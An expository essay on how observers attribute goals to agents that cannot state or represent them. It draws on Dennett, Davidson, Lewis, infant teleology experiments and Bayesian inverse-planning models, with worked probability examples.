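# Attributing goals to agents that cannot state or represent them

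## What does it mean to have a goal one cannot state?

People routinely attribute goals to agents that have never told anyone what they want. They say that a dog scratching at a gate wants to get out, that an infant stretching across a blanket is after the toy, and that a chess program is trying to win. Philosophers and psychologists call it goal attribution or goal ascription when an observer watches what an agent does and identifies the outcome its behaviour aims at. This works well enough in daily life, but it becomes puzzling when the agent has no language, lacks the observer's concept of the outcome, or perhaps has nothing inside it that represents the outcome at all. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent has a goal in the same sense as a person who says "I want to go home", and some of the disagreement comes from words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

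### Goal, desire, intention and function

*Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* (Sinigaglia and Butterfill, 2016) defines an action's goals as those of its actual or possible outcomes towards which it is directed. In its example, a woman waving her arms in the street could attract someone's attention, hail a taxi or get some exercise, perhaps all at once, but only the outcomes towards which her action is directed are its goals. The paper avoids the other use of "goal", for the mental state that directs the action. If the word meant a mental state, it would make no sense to ask whether an observer could recognise goals without first recognising minds. An encyclopedia chapter, *Goals, Cognitive Aspects of* (2008), instead defines a goal as a future state that a person wishes to attain or maintain. This excludes thermostats by definition, and would include dogs only if dogs wish for things.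 It is safer to define a goal, or aim, as an outcome towards which an agent's behaviour is directed, and to leave open the disputed question of whether the agent must also represent that outcome.

Nora, who wants tea, will typically make some. She will also feel the urge when she can't, find the thought of tea pleasant, and notice her mind going back to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which gives this example, reports that the most widely held theory treats only the tendency to act as essential. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, and nobody thinks she wants to. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that an organism desires an outcome when it is disposed to take whatever actions it *believes* are likely to produce it. This account makes belief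 a condition of desire, so it implies that an agent that can't have beliefs about means can't want anything either.

A person can desire something without having it as a goal. Janet craves a mango, but she has none in the house and doesn't feel like shopping, so nothing she does is directed at getting one. People also seem to desire things that no action could produce, such as never having been born. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, also separate the two, choosing the word "goal" over "desire" because they want to talk about specific, attainable outcomes, whereas a desire can be a general preference about how things go over a long time. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it, which can be right or wrong about the option's value. On his account, the intention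 formed after weighing such desires, rather than the desires themselves, has the function of making the world match it.

An intention adds commitment. Nora may want tea more than anything else on offer and still not have decided to make it. Michael Bratman argues that even the strongest desire is not yet an intention, because an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and feeds into further planning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Once Nora intends to make tea, for example, she has to think about milk. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an agent who acts for a reason knows what she is doing and can answer the question "Why?". On this view, that self-knowledge separates her from other animals, whose behaviour is merely purposive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a common classification of action that leaves room for such behaviour. It lists goal-directed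 activity, illustrated by Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider, separately from intentional action.

One of Anscombe's cases also shows that an agent can knowingly produce an outcome that is not one of its goals. A man hired to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. Most people would say that he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither wants nor intends their deaths.

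Biological functions belong to parts and traits. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, not to thump, even though doctors find the noise useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), many philosophers of biology explain the difference by history, defining a trait's function as the effect that led natural selection to spread or preserve it. On this account, a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning. Robert Cummins proposed a rival account that ignores history and defines a part's function by what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. On his account, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function. Neither account requires the organism, or anyone else, to think of the effect.

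### Representing an outcome and having a concept of it

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate, satisfied or unsatisfied. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, mentions scrub jays, birds that hide food and can be misled about where it is. When a jay is misled, its inner state is wrong, which is possible only because that state is about something. Some representations inform, as the jay's does. Others work more like commands, moving whatever receives them to bring something about. A represented goal would be of this second kind, such as a state that stands for being outside the gate and pushes the animal towards getting there.

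A state represents something to a system only if the system uses it, so correlation alone is not enough. The rings in a stump match the tree's age, and a forester can read the age from them, but they represent nothing to the tree because nothing in the tree uses them. An agent can also reach an outcome reliably without representing it. Someone running to catch a ball might work out where it will land and go there, or she might run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. The second method takes her to the right place without any inner state that stands for that place, and a spectator who sees only the catch cannot tell which method she used.

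Having a concept requires more. A concept is an ability to think of something as a thing of a certain kind, and it can be used in many thoughts, not just in one situation. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) prefers to call a concept a type of mental representation rather than an ability, but he also requires that it combine freely with others, a requirement philosophers call the generality constraint. For example, someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and can put anyone else she can think about in either position.

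The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* gives the general thesis that a mental state can represent the world even though its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. For example, English speakers hear a categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, so something in them sorts the sounds. A small child does this whenever she tells "rake" from "lake", even if she can't think about the sound /r/ as such or wonder whether it occurs in her own name. Similarly, an animal might have an inner state that represents the outcome of being beyond this fence without being able to think about fences in general.

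Researchers who study animals often use "concept" for any response that generalises across a category, so a claim that some species has a concept may be weaker than a philosopher would take it to be. Lacking a word is also different from lacking a concept. The same entry by Shea in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that people seem to have concepts they have no word for and cannot readily express.

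### Self-reported and interpreted goals

A self-reported goal is one that an agent states as its own. If Lucina says she was hailing a taxi, that is her self-reported goal. An interpreted goal is one that an observer attributes to an agent because it best makes sense of the agent's plans and behaviour in its circumstances. A passer-by who sees Lucina raise her arm at the kerb as a taxi approaches may conclude, without being told, that she is hailing it. The report and the interpretation often agree, which makes it easy to overlook that they rest on different evidence.

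Two descriptions of the same action can differ without contradicting each other. Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. When Lucina hails a taxi, she also stirs the air, but her movement is intentional under the first description and not the second. So an observer could describe her action truly without identifying her goal. It is difficult to tell whether a description captures an agent's goal when the agent could not have used that description herself.

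### Four ways of being unable to state a goal

An agent may represent a goal but lack the language to state it. A dog stands at a garden gate, paws at the latch and looks back at its owner. If some state in the dog represents being outside, the dog lacks only the means to report its goal, and its silence is no evidence against its having one. Whether real dogs have such states is an empirical question, but few people are willing to deny that animals have desires. Rats, for example, seem to want to get away from cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a puzzle for theories on which desiring something means representing it as good, since rats do not seem to represent anything as good.

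**The speaker lacks the concept that the observer uses.** A two-year-old breaks a cup and pushes the pieces under the sofa. Her father says she wants him to believe nothing has happened. She can talk, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that children seem to develop an explicit concept of belief that they can put into words only between three and four. If so, she did not think of her goal in her father's terms. Perhaps she wanted the pieces out of sight, or wanted to avoid hearing a raised voice.

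Adults can also be credited with goals that only later knowledge makes it possible to state. In Shea's example, ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and did not realise that both were Venus. A modern historian might say that one of them, watching the sky before dawn, was trying to observe a planet that also appears at dusk. The astronomer could have stated a goal, such as observing the morning star, but not the one the historian attributes to him.

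**The speaker has the concept but reports wrongly.** A man telephones his sister every few weeks and, when asked why, says he likes to hear how she is. But he calls only when he is short of money, and he hangs up soon after she agrees to a loan. He may be lying or sincerely mistaken about himself, but either way he has every concept, such as borrowing, that a correct report would need. Sincere error is in tension with Anscombe's idea that people who act for a reason know the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that this knowledge need not involve conscious belief, which leaves some room for a man who in a sense knows his goal but would honestly deny it.

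**The system may represent no outcome.** A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by turning the heating on and off, and a plant on a windowsill bends towards the glass. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and a colleague proposed that goal-directed behaviour, in animals and machines, meant only "purpose controlled by feed-back". By that definition, the thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed. Explicit accounts of this kind have since fallen out of favour in the philosophy of biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, though related theories of self-maintaining systems have revived. It is also unclear where representation begins. Martínez describes a large grey area in which theorists disagree even about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals of bacteria.

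If a thermostat represents nothing, it lacks any thought of warmth, not just the words for one. Either it has a goal that it doesn't represent, or it has no goal. The person chasing the ball is a partly similar case. She wants to catch it and can say so, but perhaps nothing in her represents the spot she is running to.

### Knowing the goal and what makes it the goal

Ayesha and Beatrice each move an arm and break an egg, but Ayesha is making an omelette and Beatrice is reaching for the salt. Butterfill uses this example in *Goal Ascription* to show that two actions can match in movement and outcome when only one of them is directed to that outcome. He looks for a sign that is present when, and only when, an action is directed to an outcome, and that an observer can easily detect without knowing anything about the agent's mental states. Causing the outcome isn't such a sign, because Beatrice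 also caused an egg to break. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose a better candidate, efficiency. On their account, an action is directed to an outcome if it is the most sensible way of achieving it that the circumstances allow. Tapping an egg on the rim of a bowl, for example, is a more sensible way to open it than hitting it with an elbow.

Even if efficiency were a perfect sign of an action's goal, an observer could still ask what having a goal consists in. A falling barometer is likewise good evidence of a storm, but it isn't part of what makes something a storm. Sinigaglia and Butterfill describe several candidates for what makes an action directed to an outcome. The action might stand in the right relation to an intention that specifies the outcome. It might depend on a motor representation, the kind of state that guides movements such as grasping a box. Or it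 might have the function of bringing the outcome about, without any representation. An efficient action could fit any of these accounts.

A thought experiment by McGregor and Chrisley shows how an observer can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how the agent works inside. A scientist with no notion of minds studies a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops from one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob ends up directly under the correct chute within the same five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. To predict where the blob will be after three seconds, the scientist uses its starting point, expected finishing point and top speed to work out which positions are possible. They are all on the same side as the chute the ball will fall from. She has predicted the blob's behaviour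 from its expected outcome, without knowing whether it contains a map, a crude sensor or something nobody has thought of.

Some philosophers doubt that a further fact is missing in such a case. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires just when attributing them explains its behaviour well, so for them the best interpretation of an agent and the truth about it cannot differ much. Others hold that having a goal requires a state inside the agent that represents the outcome. This disagreement matters less for the man on the telephone than for the thermostat. Almost everyone would agree that the man has some goal, and the difficulty is mostly in finding out which. There is hardly anything left to find out about the thermostat, since an engineer can draw its whole circuit, but people who accept the drawing still disagree about whether the device has a goal.

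## What justifies reading a goal from plans and circumstances?

A woman sees her neighbour leave the house on a clear morning with an umbrella. He may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may want to return the umbrella to a friend. Either goal would make sense of his behaviour. If interpretation is to yield truths about goals, and not just plausible stories, something has to make one attribution better than another. The best-known philosophical answers all start by assuming that the agent is rational, so the observer should look for the beliefs and desires that would make the behaviour sensible for an agent in that position. The answers differ on how much depends on language and on what kind of fact a goal attribution states.

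### Treating a system as a rational agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when he expects a forgotten pot to burn. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do after somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

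An observer can use the intentional stance when she cannot determine even a system's design. She decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, and then what it ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for working out what a system "ought" to believe and desire. The observer should assume that it believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who watched a friend load a gun, for example, can't easily claim that he didn't know it was loaded. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to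 see a snake. For desires, the observer starts with the basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them.

Dennett presents this as a way of getting from goals to behaviour, but an observer can also use it to infer goals from behaviour. The goal she infers has to predict more than the behaviour that suggested it. If she decides that a dog scratching at a gate wants to get out, she should expect it to run through the gate if someone opens it, and to try any gap it finds in the fence. If it ignores the open gate and goes on scratching at the latch, a better guess is that it wants something tasty on the latch.

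This requirement is also Dennett's answer to the objection that even a lectern would count as having beliefs and desires. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that nobody could practically get any other way.

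Dennett attributes beliefs and desires even to a thermostat, though he considers it the most degenerate case he can take seriously. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett argues that talk of belief and desire is legitimate only when it unifies otherwise disparate episodes. A dog that wants to get out may scratch, bark, dig or fetch its owner, and the goal unifies these actions. Bennett would exclude the thermostat because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

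Even if the thermostat has a goal, it is hard to say what the goal is. The same device, connected to a float and a valve, would control the water in a tank. Dennett therefore concedes that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and that its "beliefs" are about some unspecified thing being too much one way or the other. He then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without a redesign, so its states become more specifically about the temperature of a room. An agent with many ways of sensing and acting gives an interpreter much more evidence of its goal than an agent with one switch does.

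But does successful prediction make an attribution true? Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do, particle by particle, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting anything. To them, people would be like thermostats. Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something. In his example, Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near miss on the road. He has no idea how the human did it, because he can't see that the husband would have taken another street, or gone to another shop, and still have arrived with the wine.

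Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of "missing something" more exact. He prints frames of 900 black and white dots, each showing a pattern of five black bars with a different amount of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. By his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. When there are so many errors that no shorter description exists, there is no pattern.

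The same paper applies this to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly three live neighbours comes on, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. In principle, somebody could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. Nothing about this machine is hidden, but to predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. If she supposes that it is trying to achieve checkmate, she can look for the best move in the position instead. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but she will do far less work. Dennett counts the goal as real because assuming it makes prediction so much easier.

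### Assigning beliefs and desires together

The man with the umbrella shows why nobody can read a goal from an action alone. Suppose carrying the umbrella lowers his satisfaction by one unit, and getting soaked would lower it by ten. Taking the umbrella makes sense if he thinks the chance of rain is above one in ten. If getting soaked would lower his satisfaction by only two units, taking the umbrella makes sense only if he thinks the chance is above one in two. His neighbour learns at most that his expectation of rain, multiplied by his dislike of getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. To work out what he wants, she has to assume something about what he believes, and vice versa.

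Davidson met the same difficulty in language. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language or beliefs, a problem he called radical interpretation. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter at first knows only that the speaker holds certain sentences true. She can't tell what the sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is to hold one of the two fixed while studying the other.

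The principle of charity justifies reading a goal from plans and circumstances. If a stranger says the same unfamiliar words every time it starts to rain, the interpreter assumes that he has noticed the rain and guesses that the words are about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which asks the interpreter to find the speaker logically consistent, and correspondence, which asks her to find him mostly right about his surroundings. Davidson considers the principle a requirement for any interpretation, not a kindness, so its name is misleading. Even a mistake depends on true beliefs, since someone can be wrong about the earth's shape only if he is right about enough else for his mistake to be about the earth. Davidson applied the principle only to speakers, because he denied that creatures without language have thoughts.

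Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, reworked the problem so that it does not depend on speech. He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other conditions, and having to work out from these alone what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposes six constraints drawn from common sense about people, four of which concern Karl's language. Its sentences should follow a finite set of rules, Karl and his conversation partners should try to speak truly and expect this of each other, what he is disposed to say should normally show what he believes, and his beliefs and desires should be the same whether expressed in his words or ours.

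The other two are about what Karl believes and wants, and they matter most for an agent that can't speak. The Rationalization Principle requires the attributed beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what his body does. Lewis would state this in terms of decision theory. Of all the actions open to Karl, the one he took should have had the highest expected utility, or one of the highest. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by how likely Karl thinks that result is, as in the umbrella case.

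Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter takes Karl to believe and want what he ought to. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", but thinks it more charitable to allow for Karl's history. The interpreter should not credit Karl with beliefs he has had no reason to form, and should credit him with the mistakes she would have made on his evidence. The improved principle requires a shared way of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly her beliefs given her life, and roughly Karl's given his. It also requires a shared set of basic values that would lead to roughly her desires given her beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. Even this is approximate, since upbringing can change the values themselves, as when Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

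Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behaviour and history, and only then what his words mean. On this approach, speech is one more kind of behaviour to explain, and an agent without language can still have goals that an interpreter could find.

### What plans and situations each add

An action usually belongs to a longer plan, and the rest of the plan is also evidence of the goal. Michael Bratman holds that people's plans are partial. Someone who decides to visit her mother at the weekend can leave open how she will travel and what she will take. Her plans are also layered, because smaller intentions, such as buying a ticket, serve the larger one. They have to be consistent with each other and with what she believes, or she couldn't carry them all out. Once she has settled on the visit, she has to think about means, as Nora does with her tea.

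This is why we can infer an end from a means. A ticket to York alone fits many goals. But she has also asked a neighbour to feed the cat on Saturday, turned down a dinner in London and bought her mother's favourite biscuits. The visit explains why she needed to do each of these things, and the requirement that plans be consistent counts against goals that would need her in London that evening. Bratman's theory is about people who settle matters in advance. It is not obvious how much of it applies to a dog, which may try one way out of the yard after another without ever having a plan in Bratman's sense.

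The observer then has to rely more on the situation. Karl Popper proposed situational analysis as a method for the social sciences. It explains an act by the problem the agent faced instead of by the agent's individual psychology. In one of his examples, a pedestrian is hurrying across a busy road to catch a train. The positions of the cars, the rules of the road, his aim of reaching the station and what he can see explain his dodging and stopping. The explanation can leave out his anxieties and his childhood because most people with that aim in that place would do much the same.

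Popper still relies on aims and knowledge, but he treats them as part of the situation. An observer who doesn't know the aim therefore has to work backwards from the act to the problem it would have solved. Wanting to cross the road explains the man's zigzag path if there are cars in the way. On an empty road it doesn't explain the zigzags, so the observer should look for a different aim, such as playing a game.

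### How infants interpret a jumping circle

Infants seem to reason in a similar way before they can talk. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which one-year-olds watched a computer animation of a small circle approaching a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Using a method called habituation, the researchers showed the infants this event until they lost interest, then removed the rectangle and measured how long they looked at each of two test events. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, though nothing was in the way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do.

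The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. If they had only been comparing movements, they should have looked longer at the new, straight path. A comparison group had watched the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way, and did not look longer at the jump in the test. That makes it unlikely that infants simply find jumping more interesting.

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) report that nine-month-olds responded in the same way. They explain the results by the principle of rational action, their idea that efficiency reveals an action's goal. The jump is an efficient way to reach the large circle only when there is a barrier.

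The teleological stance explains an action by relating it to a goal and the constraints of the situation, so that someone who knows any two of these can work out the third. In the 1995 test, infants had to infer a new action from the goal and the absence of the barrier. An observer can also infer the goal from the jump and the barrier, or infer that something is in the way from the jump and the goal. In a later experiment by the same group, a screen hid the space under the jump, and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen was removed and there was no obstacle behind it. Nine-month-olds did not, so the youngest infants may be able to make only some of these inferences.

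Csibra and Gergely think that none of this requires infants to attribute thoughts to the circle. "To get to the other side" explains why the chicken crossed the road by naming the outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. Infants may use only the first kind of explanation. They acknowledge that their evidence also fits infants who attribute desires. Infants gave similar results when researchers removed every cue that the shape was alive or an agent. This counts against the idea that infants rely on motion cues, such as a thing moving by itself, which Csibra (2003) notes several theorists have proposed, in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*.

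Reasoning from the real situation alone fails when the agent is mistaken or pretending. A dog that throws itself at an unlocked gate it could push open with its nose isn't taking the most sensible way out, though it would be if the gate were locked. Csibra and Gergely suggest that older children handle such cases by imagining a situation in which the action would make sense and attributing it to the agent as a belief. On this account, the children still apply the principle of rational action, but to the world as the agent takes it to be.

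The experiments are good evidence about how people come to see goals, but much weaker evidence that the goals exist, since the circle was a shape on a screen and had no goals. The infants applied a rule that works well for people and animals to something that only moved like them. Dennett could reply that the circle would fail his test, because it did only what the animator had drawn. An infant who relied on the circle's apparent goal to predict its behaviour in new surroundings would soon be wrong.

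### Are real agents rational enough?

All these accounts assume that agents do roughly what makes sense, and people often don't. They forget things, hold contradictory beliefs and fail to notice what follows from what they believe. In experiments, many people judge that a woman with a history of political activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If an agent reasons badly, it seems that an interpreter who has to assume good reasoning will attribute goals the agent doesn't have.

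Dennett replies that the interpreter only starts by assuming a perfectly rational agent, then revises downwards as the facts require. The agent need only be rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter for what he is doing. Lewis also asks for only an approximate fit, and his version of charity already attributes to the agent the errors that anyone would have made in his place. Popper considered the principle that people act appropriately to their situation strictly false, but close enough to the truth to use.

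Cameron (2013) defends interpretationism in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* but agrees that ordinary reasoning errors rule out some standard definitions of rationality. She adapts a weaker definition from Christopher Cherniak, who requires a thinker to make some, but not all, of the appropriate inferences. This seems to be enough for attributing most goals. A man who makes the mistake about the bank teller can still catch the right bus to work, and an observer can infer where he wants to go by assuming only that he is sensible about buses.

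This reply risks letting the interpreter save any attribution by lowering her standards whenever a prediction fails. Dennett gives the example of someone who defends a bad interpretation by saying that a woman mistook bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates because of a fantasy, and then explains the fantasy by something else again. As the excuses accumulate, the description loses the brevity that made it worth having. The interpreter therefore can't excuse every failure, though there is no exact rule for when to give up.

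The reply is weakest for the man who calls his sister only when he needs money but sincerely says he calls to hear how she is. Dennett admits that the intentional stance gives no clear answer in cases of self-deception, and he thinks there is then no fact about exactly what the person believes and wants. Someone who is sure that the man has one real motive will find this hard to accept. So the objection shows that charity may fail in the cases where people most want an answer, though not that it fails in general.

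### Does interpretation discover goals or constitute them?

Suppose that the goal of returning the umbrella fits everything the neighbour does, and everything he would do in other circumstances, better than any other goal. Interpretationists say that he could not then have a different goal, because having a goal just is being best interpreted as having it. Their opponents think he could, because they treat the best interpretation only as evidence of his goal.

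To illustrate the difference, Cameron imagines explorers who land on a distant planet and conclude that the creatures there can think. If thinking requires a particular internal organisation, the creatures' behaviour may be very strong evidence, but on most such views the explorers would need to look inside them to be certain. Jerry Fodor, for example, holds that beliefs and desires are real only if they match structures in the brain. Cameron argues that thinking requires no particular organisation. If that is right, the creatures' behaviour is more than evidence that they think.

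Lewis sides with the interpretationists. He asks how the physical facts settle what a person, Karl, wants, rather than how anyone could find it out. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". But he means the best scheme for Karl's kind, not for Karl alone. If one calculator of a mass-produced model is defective, an internal state that stands for a certain stored number in the others still stands for that number in the defective one. Likewise, if Karl is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, he might desire fame even if nothing he does would suggest it. So on Lewis's view, an observer who studied only Karl could find the best interpretation of his behaviour and still be wrong about what he wants.

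Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, observes that Davidson asks what evidence would be enough for an interpreter, which makes the facts about a speaker depend on what someone could find out. Timothy Williamson has criticised Davidson for this, and Ball agrees that the facts should not be tied to an ordinary observer's abilities. For example, a creature with eyes like a bee's could have beliefs about ultraviolet colours that no human can see without instruments. Ball also rejects interpretations that depend on what a particular interpreter cares about. If a lion has goals, they should depend on the lion's interests, not the observer's.

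Dennett holds that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. In *Real Patterns*, he describes two men, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well over the years, but they disagree on some important occasions, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs and desires, a consequence many people find strange. If goals were structures in the brain, as Fodor thinks, there would be such a fact, and at least one of the two men would be wrong.

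The constitutive view also needs an account of agents who do nothing. A paralysed man may want a glass of water even though nothing he does is evidence of it. Cameron answers that a person counts as having a thought if there would be enough evidence for it in some suitable situation other than the actual one. If the man could move, he would reach for the glass. This keeps goals tied to behaviour, but the interpreter now has to decide which changes to the man's situation would leave his goals the same. Someone who thinks interpretation only discovers goals can say more simply that the man wants water and his paralysis keeps him from showing it.

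## How is the inference made, and what does it leave undecided?

Inverse planning turns the interpreter's task into a calculation. An observer lists the goals that an agent might have and works out how an agent with each goal would probably act in the situation. She then favours the goals that made the observed actions likely. Like the principle of charity, the method assumes that agents act more or less sensibly, but it expresses how sensibly as a number. Researchers can therefore compare the method's results with people's judgements, and can prove that an observer could never learn certain things about an agent's goal, however long she watched.

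### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the goal's probability before the agent acts. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would act as the observed agent did. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to one.

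To find the likelihood, she needs a theory of how agents choose. If she assumed that agents always take the shortest route, a single false step would rule out a goal completely, though real agents stumble and dither. Baker and colleagues assume instead that better actions are more probable but not certain. In a maze where every step costs the same, an action's probability falls exponentially with the distance it leaves to the goal:

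P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(−β × distance left)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The choice parameter β (beta) stands for the agent's reliability. If β is zero, the agent picks at random, and the higher β is, the more often it takes the shortest route.

Suppose a dog comes to a fork in a garden path. Turning left leaves three steps to a bowl of food and five to the gate. Turning right leaves five steps to the food and three to the gate. The observer thinks the dog is equally likely to want either, and she sets β to 1. The dog turns left. If it wants the food, the probability of that turn was exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.88. If it wants the gate, the probability was 0.12. Since the priors were equal, the probability that it wants the food is now 0.88.

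Later the dog meets the same fork and turns left again. Two left turns have a probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.78, if it wants the food, and 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.014, if it wants the gate. After scaling these to sum to 1, the probability that it wants the food is 0.98. The observer can also predict the dog's next turn by averaging over the two goals, weighted by their probabilities. On a third visit, she should expect a left turn with a probability of 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12, or about 0.87.

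These figures depend on her assumptions. If the dog has just eaten, and she starts with a probability of only 0.2 that the food is its goal, two left turns raise that probability to 0.93. If the dog is so distractible that β is 0.1, one left turn raises it from 0.50 to just 0.55.

### Comparing the calculation with human judgement

In the first of three experiments by Baker and colleagues, sixteen people watched a small circle move around a grid with a wall and three marked places, A, B and C. The experimenters told them the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the three places, then stopped the animation partway through and asked how likely each goal was.

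They then compared people's ratings with the results of several versions of the calculation. A version in which the circle had one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Allowing the goal to change raised this to 0.97. But a crude shortcut, guessing that the circle wanted whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96. Agents mostly move straight towards their goals, so the shortcut and the full calculation usually give nearly the same answer.

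The shortcut and the full calculation give different results when an agent passes up an opportunity. In some trials the wall had a gap that gave the shortest route to B, but the circle went around the wall. Its next steps were equally good for A and B, so the shortcut rated the two about equally. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and the full calculation also favoured A, because an agent that wanted B would have used the gap. If the circle then turned towards B, people quickly changed their minds. People's initial preference for A is better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations are, because it shows that they took account of a route the circle could have taken but didn't.

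In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. The version with changeable goals correlated with their ratings at 0.95, the shortcut at 0.91 and the version with one fixed goal at 0.57.

The third experiment was about goals that include stops along the way. Baker and colleagues note that an infinite number of goals fit any behaviour, because an observer can explain every wobble in a path by adding another stop. Somebody who strays from the direct route home may have wanted to visit the market, or may just have wandered. If she passes the market from several different starting points, and it is well out of her way each time, she probably means to go there. This inference follows from Bayes' rule, because a goal with an extra stop has a lower prior and so becomes the more probable explanation only if it makes the observed path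 much more probable.

Twenty-three people saw up to four paths and predicted which way the circle would go from a new starting point. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with a version of the calculation that allowed for one stop, but −0.03 with a version that had a single fixed goal, because that version always predicted the most direct path.

Baker and colleagues fitted β separately to each of the three experiments. The version of the calculation that let goals change did best in the first two, and the version that allowed stops did best in the third. The results make inverse planning a good account of how people infer goals in simple mazes, but like the experiments with infants, they can't show how often such inferences are true.

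### Goals that watching alone cannot separate

The dog at the fork might not want the food at all. It might want to be near the smell of the food. As long as the smell comes from the bowl, each turn leaves the same distance to both, so the two goals have the same likelihood after any number of turns. If the observer starts with a probability of a third each for food, smell and gate, and keeps β at 1, the probabilities change as follows (rounded to two places):

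| What the observer sees | Food | Smell | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One left turn | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Two left turns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Then a right turn, with the smell now at the gate | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

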